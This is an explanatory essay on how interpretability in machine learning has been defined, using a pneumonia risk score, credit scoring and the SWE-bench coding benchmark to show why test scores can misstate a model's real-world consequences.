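# What interpretability means in machine learning, and why it has no agreed formal definition

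## What interpretability is taken to mean

In machine learning, interpretability is the ability to explain how a model works and the results it gives in terms a person can understand. Researchers began to study it seriously in the 2010s, as machine learning spread into medicine, criminal justice and finance. They have since proposed many definitions, which do not all describe the same thing.

### Models, training and black boxes

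A model is a function that takes in data and returns a prediction. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) write it as f_θ(x), where x is the measurement that goes in and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, numbers inside the function whose values come from earlier data. One item of x, such as a patient's age, is an input variable.

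In older, rule-based programs, the programmer chose every rule. In machine learning, the programmer specifies only how the program learns to make its predictions (Beisbart and Räz 2022, *Philosophy of science at sea*). The dominant form is supervised learning, in which an engineer collects training data, which are examples with the right answer attached, such as the records of past pneumonia patients and whether each one died. A formula called the loss turns the model's errors on these data into a single number, which is larger when the errors are worse, and the computer adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The engineer keeps some records out of training as a test set and checks afterwards how well the model predicts those. This test-set performance is the usual measure of how good a model is, and much of the demand for interpretability comes from people who think it leaves something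 out.

Three kinds of model come up often in discussions of interpretability. A linear model multiplies each input variable by a weight and adds up the products. A decision tree is a branching series of questions (is the patient over 65? is the blood pressure low?) that ends in a prediction. A neural network passes the input through layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple nonlinear function to the total and passes the result on. Large networks have billions of weights.

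A black box is a model whose inner workings a person cannot see or cannot follow. A company that sells access to a language model may keep the parameters secret, so outsiders cannot see them. But even a researcher who has every parameter of a neural network may find it hard to follow how it works. Beisbart and Räz write that scientists cannot easily match the activity inside the network to anything they recognise in the data, because so many units interact. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that computer scientists still struggle to understand why AI systems produce the outputs they do.

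### A pneumonia score

Definitions are easier to compare on a model small enough to fit on an index card. Imagine one that estimates how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. A patient gets 2 points for being over 65, 3 points for low blood pressure and minus 2 for asthma, and a total of 4 or more means "high risk". Let a, b and c equal 1 when the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. Then

s = 2a + 3b − 2c, and the output is "high risk" if s ≥ 4.

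This is a linear model with a cut-off. It has four parameters: three weights and the threshold.

Explaining its steps means describing the procedure, which is to start from zero, add or subtract the points, and compare the total with 4. Someone who knows the procedure can score any patient. Explaining a result means accounting for one output. A 72-year-old with low blood pressure and asthma gets 2 + 3 − 2 = 3 points and does not count as high risk. The explanation is the asthma, since the total would be 5 without it. A 50-year-old with low blood pressure and no asthma also gets 3 points, but the explanation is age, since this patient does not get the 2 points the older one does.

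Three yes-or-no variables allow only eight kinds of patient, and only one of them reaches 4 points, so the outputs can be described more briefly without mentioning points. A patient is "high risk" exactly when they are over 65 and have low blood pressure and no asthma. A decision tree with three questions would produce the same eight outputs by different steps. A person can therefore know every output of the score and still be wrong about how it is calculated, though few people would mind this in a score small enough to fit on an index card.

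The card's negative weight for asthma has a real precedent. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted the probability of death from pneumonia and assigned less risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A nurse adding up the points on the card can see that asthma lowers the score, but not why the training data would make its weight negative.

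### Definitions in words

One widely used definition comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Starting from a dictionary entry for "interpret", they defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". This is broad enough to cover explaining the whole procedure on the card, one patient's total, or the pattern in the records, to either a nurse or a statistician. They separated global interpretability, knowing what patterns are present in general, from local interpretability, knowing the reasons for a specific decision. This distinction was a hypothesis about what different tasks need, and their definition covers both kinds. They acknowledged that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive" and that psychologists had only begun to work out what makes one explanation better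 than another.

The wording also leaves open whether the explanation has to be true. Presumably Doshi-Velez and Kim meant the verb "explain" to imply that it does. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) adopt their definition and focus mostly on this requirement, which they call faithfulness, meaning that the explanation has to reflect what the model actually computes. They warn that a false but convincing explanation produces unwarranted confidence. On the pneumonia card, the explanation "this patient is low-risk because she is young" would be wrong, even though the 72-year-old's daughter would understand it perfectly.

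Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", where a decision is any output of an AI system. One model can therefore be more interpretable than another. Miller credits the definition to a survey by Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and justification in machine learning*, but the sentence that Beisbart and Räz quote from that survey differs. According to that sentence, a system is interpretable if its "operations can be understood by a human", either by looking inside the system or through an explanation that someone or something produces. Understanding how a system operates is a larger task than understanding what caused one of its outputs.

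The word "cause" lets Miller set aside justification, an account of why a decision is good that need not describe how the system reached it. Someone could justify a high-risk label by saying "Older patients with low blood pressure belong in hospital" without having looked at the points. Miller also takes from psychology and philosophy the finding that people seldom want the complete cause. They ask why one thing happened rather than another, and are content with the one or two causes that make the difference. If someone asks why the 72-year-old is not high-risk, rather than high-risk, "asthma" is a full answer. A printout of every addition would be a record of causes, but Miller argues that handing someone such a record does not count as giving an explanation, even if that person could work one out from it.

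Been Kim, who co-wrote the dictionary-based definition, had co-written a quite different one a few months earlier. In *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) take interpretability to mean that someone using a method can predict its output accurately and efficiently. They measured this in a small pilot by recording accuracy and minutes per question. Three people answered 21 questions each, and for each question they assigned a new image to one of several groups. They were shown either all the images in each group, a few typical ones (prototypes), prototypes together with "criticisms" (images that the prototypes do not represent well), or a small random selection. Three people are too few to show which display is best, but no other definition considered here translates so directly into a score.

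The drawback is that someone can predict a model's output without understanding how the model works. A nurse who has memorised "over 65, low blood pressure, no asthma" will predict the pneumonia score perfectly and instantly, even if she has never heard that it uses points.

In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) shift the object again, this time away from the model. They consider interpretability on its own too broad to be useful, since interpreting data could mean anything from designing an experiment to drawing a chart. They instead define interpretable machine learning as using models for the "extraction of relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem that audience has chosen. A doctor diagnosing one patient wants different knowledge from an engineer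 checking an image classifier for racial discrimination. The hospital statistician who notices the minus 2, goes back to the records and finds that asthma patients died less often has done interpretable machine learning in this sense, and what she has learned is about patients. The definition in the published version of the paper, which Beisbart and Räz quote, covers relationships "either contained in data or learned by the model", so facts about the model count too.

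Murdoch and colleagues also give the most explicit criteria for success, which are predictive accuracy (the model fits the data), descriptive accuracy (the interpretation objectively captures what the model has learned) and relevancy to the audience. An attempt at interpretation can fail any one of these while meeting the other two. For example, even a perfectly accurate description of a model that predicts pneumonia poorly reveals little about pneumonia.

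The definition from physics, published by Gambhir and colleagues in June 2026, concerns a model's structure. They define interpretability as the ability to understand, or at least approximate, a model's inner workings and how it arrives at its output. They add that it has nothing to do with whether the parameter values make sense, since Newton's law of gravitation would be equally interpretable if the gravitational constant were 1. By the same reasoning, the pneumonia card is as interpretable with minus 2 for asthma as with plus 2. Connecting the minus 2 to medicine falls under what they call explainability, the ability to map an interpretation of the model onto existing knowledge in the field.

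| Definition | What the explanation is about | For whom | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | A machine-learning system, in whole or in part | A human | The terms are understandable |
| Miller | The cause of a decision | An observer | A matter of degree: how well the observer understands the cause |
| Biran and Cotton, as Beisbart and Räz quote them | The system's operations | A human | The human understands them, by looking inside or from an explanation |
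| Kim and colleagues | The method's results | A user | The user predicts them correctly and quickly |
| Murdoch and colleagues | Relationships in the data (in the published version, also in the model) | A particular audience | An accurate model, an accurate description of it, and insight into the audience's problem |
| Gambhir and colleagues | The model's inner workings | Its user, typically a scientist | The user can say, at least roughly, what the parts represent and how outputs depend on inputs |

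These differences matter because the definitions can disagree about actual models. Suppose an engineer trains a neural network with ten thousand parameters on the same hospital records, and it happens to give the same output as the card for all eight kinds of patient. By the standard of Kim and colleagues, the network and the card are equally interpretable, because the nurse's memorised rule predicts both. If the standard is that a person understands the operations, the card easily meets it and the network probably doesn't, since the rule describes none of its ten thousand parameters. The result is less clear under Miller's definition. "Asthma" is still what makes the difference for the 72-year-old, so an observer understands something about the cause, but she has no idea what happens between the input and the output. Gambhir and colleagues allow approximation, so the network might count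 as partly interpretable. The statistician could learn about asthma from either model, which is enough under the 2019 preprint wording of Murdoch and colleagues.

### Interpretability and explainability

The term "explainability" adds to the confusion. Many writers treat it as a synonym for interpretability. Miller says he equates the two, and a briefing by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces interpretability as "also often referred to as explainability". Others insist that the terms differ, but they disagree on how.

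For Gambhir and colleagues, a person first interprets the structure and then explains it by connecting it to what the field already knows, as in the asthma example. They think that, in general, a model can't be explainable without being interpretable to some extent. The US standards agency NIST (2021) also treats interpretability and explainability as distinct requirements, but it defines interpretation in almost the opposite way, as placing an output in context so that it relates to the system's purpose and to the goals and values of its users. A physicist and a reader of the NIST report could agree that a model is "interpretable but not explainable" and mean nearly opposite things.

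Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that neural networks are already explainable, however large. Listing the laws or mechanisms that lead to an output explains it, even if the list is very long. As models grow, people become less able to understand the explanation. On their account, a person interprets an explanation by turning it into another that is easier to understand. The ten thousand multiplications inside the imaginary network would be an explanation of its output for the 72-year-old, and "because she has asthma" would be an interpretation of that explanation.

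This distinction usefully shows where the difficulty lies, but Beisbart and Räz find it rather stipulative. They fairly point out that researchers who try to make a network interpretable usually want to understand it, and don't feel that they already have an explanation that needs simplifying. Beisbart and Räz would rather treat the two words as synonyms and define both through understanding.

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who work with language-processing models, out of 94 they had contacted, between December 2023 and September 2024. Ten worked in industry, mostly as data scientists, and five were university researchers. Seven said "interpretability" and "explainability" were interchangeable, while the rest drew a clear line between them. When asked for definitions, ten connected explainability with a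 model's outputs, specifically why it made a particular prediction, and ten connected interpretability with the model's inner workings, whatever the output.

Only eight people distinguished the terms, but ten tied explainability to outputs, so at least two of those who called the words interchangeable still gave explainability the narrower meaning. People tend to use "interpretability" for steps and "explainability" for results, but the tendency is too weak for a reader to rely on. The academics, who write the definitions, varied more in their usage than the practitioners did. Dhaini and colleagues warn against generalising from so small a sample, but other people mix the terms too. Madsen and colleagues quote a 2017 review of AI by the British House of Lords, whose expert witnesses used "transparency", "interpretability" and "explainability", sometimes interchangeably.

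Readers can't reliably tell from either word what kind of explanation is meant, so it is safer to ask whether the explanation covers how the model works or why it gave a particular output.

### Lipton's observation

Lipton observed in 2016 that interpretability had no formal technical meaning, yet researchers regularly described one model as interpretable and another as not. He saw two possible explanations. Either everybody agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined, in which case many of these claims had no clear meaning.

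Zachary Lipton concluded in "The Mythos of Model Interpretability" (2016) that interpretability was ill-defined, based on how the literature used the term. People wanted interpretability for different reasons: to trust a model, to get hypotheses about causes, to judge whether it would work somewhere new, or to give a human decision-maker useful information. They also differed on which properties made a model interpretable. Lipton used humans as an example. A single agreed concept should not class them as both interpretable and black boxes, but they are interpretable in one popular sense, because they can say why they made a decision, and black boxes in another, because nobody can follow the workings of the brain that made it.

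Later work has mostly supported him. If researchers had already agreed on a definition and just not written it down, the definitions they went on to write should have been nearly identical, but those in the table above differ. Madsen and colleagues use Doshi-Velez and Kim's wording but concede that even this is not agreed on, and Gambhir and colleagues say it is an open question whether their own definitions are good. Attempts to define interpretability mathematically have not been generally accepted either.

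The definitions in the table may agree on one thing. All of them involve a person, and in nearly all of them that person comes to understand something about a model or through it. This agreement is limited, though. Beisbart and Räz remark that defining interpretability in terms of understanding does not help much until it is clear what explanation, interpretation and understanding are, and philosophers have long argued about those. Lipton's advice is more modest and does not depend on settling these questions. He recommends that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should first fix a specific definition and then show that the model meets it.

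## Why a good test score may not be enough

An engineer can score any supervised model on held-out data without knowing how it works. Lipton thought that people ask for interpretability when this score is no longer a good guide to the consequences of using the model. His explanation fits most of the reasons researchers give for wanting interpretability, but it doesn't show whether interpretability would solve the problem or whether something else might solve it better.

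### Lipton's argument

Lipton notes that the usual scores use only a model's predictions and the correct answers. People who already have these scores still ask for an interpretation, so they must want something that neither the predictions nor any number calculated from them captures. The common thread Lipton found in these requests was a mismatch between test-set performance and the real-world consequences of deploying the model.

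The inference is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show what is missing. The missing element could be just comfort, since a person may feel more at ease with a model she understands even if the understanding has no practical use. Sometimes the law requires the explanation itself. Shen (2022) points out in *Trust in AI* that under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must identify the main factors behind the credit score, however well the score predicts.

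People may also want something that no interpretation can supply. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, imagines stakeholders who insist that whoever decides on loans should understand what a loan is. No explanation technique could make an ordinary supervised model meet that demand. Machine-learning researchers often gave the reason in his title for their work, and Lipton complained that few of them had asked doctors exactly what they wanted.

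### Test loss and deployment cost

Lipton describes the mismatch in words, but it is easier to see in symbols. Suppose the test set has n records, where xᵢ is the data on case i and yᵢ is the correct answer. The test score is an average loss:

L = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(xᵢ) when the truth was yᵢ. Once the model is in use, people act on its predictions. Suppose it meets m new cases. Let aⱼ be the action someone takes because of the prediction for case j, and let y′ⱼ be what then happens. The deployment cost is an average too, but of different things:

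C = (1/m) × [c(a₁, y′₁) + … + c(aₘ, y′ₘ)]

Here c is the harm or expense of taking action aⱼ when the outcome is y′ⱼ. A low L is good evidence of a low C only if the penalty ℓ rises and falls with c, the new cases resemble the test records, and the actions don't change the cases in ways the records don't reflect. Someone also has to be able to write c down, because otherwise nobody can check the other conditions.

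Even in the simplest applications, the penalty for a model's errors differs from the harm they do. A plain count of errors gives the same weight to sending home a patient who then dies as to admitting one who would have recovered at home. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of a clinical system optimized for cholesterol control without regard to whether patients will stick to the treatment.

Differences between the test data and the new cases are harder to spot because engineers usually make a test set by splitting one collection of records at random. Any quirk of the collection then appears in both the training and test data. Lipton imagines a set of photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier that labels everything orange a basketball will do well on the held-out photographs but mislabel oranges. Shen reports that a common version of this mistake in medicine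 is to test a model on data from one hospital and conclude that it will work at another.

Using a model can also change the data. In Lipton's example of crime forecasting, if police send more officers wherever a model predicts crime, the model may help perpetuate the over-policing of those neighbourhoods and the imprisonment that follows, and its accuracy score does not measure this. Shen cites research on a similar loop in commercial services, where a model that minimises average loss can work badly for a minority of users. Those users then leave, so the next round of training data contains even fewer of them.

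In some cases nobody knows how to write the goal as a formula. A hiring algorithm should select a productive workforce in an ethical and legal way, and Lipton asks how anyone would write a function that measures ethics or legality. If someone could, engineers would add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that a designer who writes down protections for particular groups may still miss biases that nobody thought of. For example, researchers found gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, only after the embeddings had been built.

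### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the full story of the asthma case, which Lipton uses to illustrate how acting on a model can invalidate it. In the mid-1990s an organisation called Cost-Effective HealthCare funded a large study of whether machine learning could predict a pneumonia patient's probability of death. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for people at low risk, safer. One of the study's datasets had 46 input variables for each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died.

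Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, as measured by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset the neural network reached 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

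They did so because of a third method, which was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. One of its rules was that asthma lowered the risk of dying. This pattern arose because people with asthma were treated aggressively, usually by direct admission to intensive care. According to slides by Caruana (2017), they also tend to seek care sooner. The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the pattern too, since the rule-based method had.

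An example with invented numbers shows what could have gone wrong. Suppose that of 100 asthma patients, 5 die under intensive care and 15 would die without it. The records contain only patients who received the care, so a model trained on them predicts a risk of 5%, which is exactly right for those records. Now suppose a hospital admits everyone whose predicted risk is at least 10% and sends the rest home. All 100 asthma patients go home, and 15 of them die instead of 5. The model's test score stays the same, because the test set consists of the same kind of old records.

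The safer model gets a worse score. Suppose the loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting death as 1 and survival as 0. On the records of asthma patients, a model that predicts a 5% risk of death has an average loss of 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. A model that predicts 15%, the correct risk without intensive care, has a higher average loss of 0.05 × 0.85² + 0.95 × 0.15² = 0.0575.

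| Predicted risk for asthma patients | Average loss on the old records | What the hospital does | Deaths per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | Sends them home | 15 |
| 15% | 0.0575 | Admits them to intensive care | 5 |

An engineer who picks the model with the lower loss picks the one that leads to 10 more deaths. Using the other model wouldn't show that it was better, because the patients it sends to intensive care would still die at a rate of 5%, and its predictions of their risk of death would always look too high.

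In the actual study, the researchers never used the neural networks on patients, so no patient was harmed. They knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, such as removing the asthma variable or retraining without the asthma patients, but they decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received more aggressive treatment, a network might recommend sending them home. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could find the weight responsible and change it.

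Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed one of the datasets with a newer kind of model, which adds up a separate risk curve for each input variable and a few heat maps for pairs of variables. A doctor can inspect each curve. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original study had missed. The model also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease and to patients with a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later account of the same work, adds heart disease to the list and states the belief that the 1990s network had also learned the chest pain and heart disease patterns. Nobody examined the old network to check, but the original worry about unknown faults looks reasonable in hindsight.

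### Credit scores

People can also change the data deliberately. A higher credit score should mean that a person is more likely to repay a loan. According to Lipton, FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its models by logistic regression on variables such as the average age of a person's accounts, the number of late payments and the debt ratio. Applicants can manipulate several of these. Someone who owes $2,000 on cards with a combined limit of $5,000 is using 40% of her available credit. If she gets the limit raised to $10,000 and spends no more than before, she is using only 20%, but she is no better able to pay her debts. If enough people do this, a score that predicted repayment well on past records may stop predicting it well.

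This case fits the first half of Lipton's diagnosis better than the second. The test score doesn't reflect how well the model works in deployment, but FICO's model was already interpretable by most standards, and FICO gave interpretability as a reason for choosing that type of model. Applicants who know which variables count can game them, and FICO and Experian, another credit company, even suggest guides to improving one's rating. A lender might use the same knowledge to guess which variables people will manipulate, but a less transparent score might have held up better.

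### A coding test that lost its value

Scores for language models can mislead in similar ways. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in August 2024, became a standard measure of progress in AI coding. Each problem comes from an issue that programmers had resolved in one of 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of the issue and the code from before the fix. It then writes a change to the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies tests that the model cannot see.

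*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026. Experienced engineers had audited 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description didn't mention. One accepted only solutions containing a function called "get_annotation", so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail. About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, were flawed, so a model could hardly have scored much above 84% honestly, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

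Models had also seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Google's model could do so from just a problem's identification number. The test set was no longer a held-out sample, so a rising score partly measured how much of it a model had seen.

Even if the test's own answers were sound, it might have measured the wrong thing, since a project's maintainers care about more than whether the code runs. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) directly compares test results with maintainers' judgements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of three of the projects review 296 AI-written changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.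 The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements. The AI systems had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what they can do.

OpenAI looked for a better test and first recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because a new audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, suggested that about 30% of those problems were broken too. If so, the 80.3% pass rate must have included passes on broken problems.

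Both audits mostly examined the problems and the tests, and neither required anyone to understand the inside of a network. Interpretability, in a loose sense, played a small part. OpenAI first suspected that its model had seen the answers when it solved 31 problems that should have been almost impossible. For one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. So when a model's test score doesn't match how well it works in use, people can ask for better tests just as naturally as for interpretations.

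### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness in the problem formalisation, meaning that the mathematical statement of the task leaves out something that matters. They distinguish this from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can calculate how uncertain it is and allow for it.

The invented pneumonia figures show the difference. If 5 of 100 treated asthma patients die, the usual statistical methods put the underlying death rate between about 2% and 11%. This range reflects uncertainty, and more records would narrow it. But the death rate without intensive care is 15%, which is outside the range. Even a million more records of treated patients would only make the hospital more confident about the death rate with intensive care, when it needs to know the rate without it.

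Some of their examples match Lipton's, such as ethical aims that are too abstract to encode. Others extend his list. Nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so no set of safety tests is complete. A scientist who wants knowledge from a model can't fully state what would count as knowledge. Two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may each have an exact definition even though nobody knows how much of one they would have to give up for the other.

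Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow two exceptions. A system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use thoroughly enough to trust it despite its imperfections. Their examples are advertisement servers, the sorting of post by postal code, and the systems that keep aircraft from colliding. A mid-air collision has significant consequences, so the aircraft example must fall under the second exception. That exception therefore allows enough experience of a system in real use to replace an explanation even when lives are at stake.

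### Demand, help and necessity

People demand interpretability because a model's test score may not reflect the consequences of deploying it. Why people demand interpretability, whether it helps, and whether it is necessary are separate questions, but writers on the subject sometimes conflate them. Shen collects examples of the strongest claim, that interpretability is necessary, including an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that calls opening algorithms to interpretation "a necessary first step" towards trust.

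There is good reason to think that interpretability sometimes helps people find faults. Readable models exposed the asthma pattern in the 1990s and the chest-pain pattern later. Shen denies that interpretability is necessary, but accepts that looking inside a model can reveal a fault with little or no test data, and before anyone has defined exactly what they want from the model. One network recognised pictures of chocolate sauce partly by the spoons in them. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will do badly on pictures of chocolate sauce without a spoon. Finding out how often interpretability catches such faults in practice will take experiments, not just a few examples.

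The claim of necessity is much harder to defend. In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that interpretability is usually a means to another goal, such as avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to reach it. Focusing on interpretability "artificially constrains the solution space" because it treats one possible solution as the problem. This seems right when people can state the goal clearly. A bank that wants equal approval rates for two groups of equally creditworthy applicants can compare the rates without knowing how the model works. The argument is less persuasive when people can't state the goal, which is the situation that Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, had most in mind.

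Lipton also wrote, in the 2018 version of his paper, that richer loss functions and better performance measures could narrow the gap for some problems. For example, a hospital could make a missed death count twenty times as much as an unnecessary admission. The penalties would then better match the harm each error does, but this wouldn't have saved the asthma patients. The heavier penalty would raise predicted risks in general, but the model would still rate asthma patients as safer than similar patients without asthma, because the records contain no untreated asthma patients. Lipton didn't expect a formula to solve fairness either, since people struggle to define what success would be.

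A third objection comes from medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Good explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they thought removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that they were wrong. Grote discusses this view in *The Allure of Simplicity* under the name of reliabilism. It holds that a system should be judged by whether careful testing has shown that it works for a specific task, and that rejecting a more accurate model because it is a black box means accepting avoidable deaths.

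People who hold this view argue that the model in the asthma case correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would have been to use that prediction to decide who gets the care. If the records had shown what treatment each patient received, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. So they recommend choosing data that suit the decision and then testing the system in a trial.

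This is a fair account of what went wrong, but someone has to notice the problem before they can choose better data. In the 1990s study, the researchers noticed it by reading a rule. A trial would probably have revealed it too, though possibly through the deaths of patients with asthma. Caruana and colleagues add that it is usually unethical to withhold or randomise care just to get unbiased records, so the ideal data may never exist. They also doubt that hospitals have to give up accuracy for a readable model. On the pneumonia data, their readable model reached an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so the readable model came very close to them. That result comes from a table of 46 variables, however, and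 Shen notes that in many other important applications no transparent model has matched the best black boxes.

A doctor who can't make sense of a prediction may ignore it when it is right or follow it when it is wrong, so a slightly less accurate model that she can weigh against her own judgement might do patients more good. Yoon (2021) argues that interpretability deserves priority alongside empirical testing, especially as models begin to make high-risk decisions themselves. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. This seems to conflict with Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, which act without human intervention and are trusted without explanation. The difference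 is probably that most medical AI lacks the long record of real use that aircraft systems have.

Shen makes the most general argument. A user's requirements form a "trust contract", which specifies the data the model will receive, the tasks used to judge it and what counts as success. Users can find out whether the model will fulfil the contract if they can run it on any data and any task. They can do this with a black box, so interpretability is not necessary. Shen also argues that interpretability is not sufficient for complex models, just as programmers don't trust a large program from reading its code alone and insist on running it.

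The proof is valid, but it assumes that the user can write down the contract and get the data. Shen admits that ethical requirements can be hard to express as something a computer can calculate, and thinks people should work harder at this. That may be good advice for the long run, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide this year whether to use a model and can't yet say what would make it unfair. In the pneumonia study, the contract data would have been records of asthma patients who did not receive intensive care, and there were hardly any.

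But running a black box can reveal more than its accuracy. The 1990s researchers could have given the neural network the record of a patient without asthma, changed only the asthma entry to "yes", and seen whether the predicted risk fell. They would then have known that the network treated asthma as protective. With 46 input variables, they could have tested each one in an afternoon, and the 1,035 possible pairs soon after. Shen would count this as black-box interaction, because it doesn't involve looking at the network's weights. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, it could also count as interpretability, because it presents something about the model in terms a doctor understands. Part of the disagreement over whether interpretability is necessary is therefore about what the word covers.

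## Explaining the steps: following how the model works

Changing one entry in a patient's record and checking whether the prediction changes shows what a model responds to, but not how it gets from the record to the prediction. Lipton uses "transparency" to mean a person's ability to follow that process. He looks for it in the model as a whole, its individual parts, and its training algorithm. A model can be transparent in one of these ways but not the others.

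### Simulatability

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. A person can easily do this with the pneumonia card. A linear model with 10,000 input variables needs the same kind of arithmetic, but at five seconds per multiplication, one prediction would take about 14 hours. People therefore tend to prefer linear models in which training has set most of the weights to zero.

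Decision trees are harder to judge. Each prediction from a tree of depth 20 depends on the answers to up to 20 yes-or-no questions. Each level of questions can double the number of paths, so the tree can have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves, the end points that give its predictions. A doctor with one patient answers at most 20 questions, which might take two minutes. An inspector who wants to know everything the tree could predict might have to read all the leaves, which would take about twelve days without a break at one per second.

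"Simple" can mean that one prediction takes few steps or that the whole model is small, and Lipton suggests treating these as two subtypes of simulatability. The doctor needs predictions that take few steps, while the inspector needs a small model. For a linear model the two are the same, because every prediction uses every weight.

A large neural network fails on both counts, but a small one may not. With three input variables, two hidden units and one output, a network has eight connecting weights, and a person could work out its prediction with pencil and paper. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since a big enough one can be harder to follow than a compact network. He admits that "reasonable" time is subjective, but thinks human limits keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

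### Decomposability

Decomposability requires every input variable, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. A question in a decision tree, such as whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, can have one. A weight in a linear model seems to represent the strength of the link between an input variable and the outcome. The weight between two hidden units of a neural network usually has no obvious meaning.

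Linear models fail this test if their input variables are anonymous, or if engineers have calculated them from other data in complicated ways. Even with plain input variables, the weights can mislead. Lipton's example is that the link between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes variables such as old age. Some invented figures for 2,000 people show how this happens:

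| | Vaccinated people who got flu | Unvaccinated people who got flu |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 4 of 200 (2%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| 65 and over | 136 of 800 (17%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Everyone | 140 of 1,000 (14%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

Let v equal 1 for vaccinated people and let o equal 1 for people of 65 and over. A linear model that knows only about vaccination will learn

risk = 8% + 6% × v

whereas a model that also knows people's ages will learn

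risk = 5% + 15% × o − 3% × v.

The weight on vaccination goes from plus 6 to minus 3, although both models use the same records and neither contains a mistake. In these records, older people catch flu more often and are more likely to be vaccinated, so in the first model vaccination partly stands in for age. The second model compares people of the same age group. Someone who reads the plus 6 as "vaccination causes flu" has misunderstood the model, even if she can do all its arithmetic in her head.

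A tree has a similar weakness, because the meaning of a question depends on the questions above it. At the top of the tree, a question about vaccination applies to every patient, but below "is the patient over 65?" it applies only to patients in one age group.

*On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) gives another reason for caution. It uses Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have almost the same regression line, averages and correlations but look completely different on a graph. A person can understand the line perfectly without knowing which of the four datasets it came from.

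### Algorithmic transparency

A person can also try to understand how training works. For a linear model, the loss forms a bowl with a single lowest point, so engineers can prove that training will reach it, even on data nobody has collected yet. Lipton thinks this could give some confidence in a system that retrains automatically.

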